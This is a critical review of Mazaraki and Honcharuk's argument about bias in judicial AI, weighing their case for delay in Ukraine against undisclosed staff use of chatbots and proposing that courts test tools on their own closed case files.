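Mazaraki and Honcharuk (2025) argue in *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* that no model can be fully impartial, because it learns from judgments that reflect judges' biases and barely cover some parties and types of case. They think courts can still limit this bias. They recommend that, before spending on tools, Ukraine pay for well-documented data, secure systems, staff who can evaluate a model, and contracts that let courts audit it.

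Until then, Mazaraki and Honcharuk would allow only supporting tasks, such as finding case law and checking drafts for errors or missing provisions. They cite Council of Europe guidance against using a tool to decide cases if nobody can audit its training data or source code. That would rule out most leading commercial models, since their developers disclose so little.

In Ewert v. Canada (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the prison service had broken its legal duty by using risk scores without checking whether they worked for Indigenous prisoners. The court did not ban the scores. A similar rule for courts that use language models would require testing the models separately on the kinds of case that rarely produce a published judgment.

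Their cost estimate is weaker. They estimate that a court system would cost €10 million to €20 million to introduce and €1 million to €3 million a year to run, which they think Ukraine's courts can't afford. No country has published such costs, and the only source they cite for the estimate is a web article about AI in healthcare.

The main argument against waiting is that court staff already use these models. Mazaraki and Honcharuk themselves describe two American federal judges who withdrew rulings after staff had used ChatGPT and Perplexity without disclosing it. If a court buys nothing, its staff may still use the same models in their browsers, with no logs and no audit. Judges are biased too, for example when a prosecutor's proposed sentence pulls theirs towards it, so the fair comparison is between a judge with the tool and the same judge without it. And if no data can be free of bias,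 a court that waits for unbiased data will never get it.

Software that removes names helps courts publish more judgments, so delaying it would also delay the better collection that Mazaraki and Honcharuk want. They count it among the low-risk uses, so there is less disagreement than their title suggests.

The case for waiting to use a tool is strongest when it suggests how a judge should decide, because a judge who follows a skewed suggestion produces a real judgment that can enter the next training corpus. A court could first run the tool on its own closed files, including the unpublished ones, and compare the suggestions with its judges' decisions. That costs far less than rebuilding a national database, and it doesn't require the developer to disclose its training text. Search tools need some of this checking too, because a program that looks for provisions missing from a draft can only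 compare the draft with the judgments in its collection.
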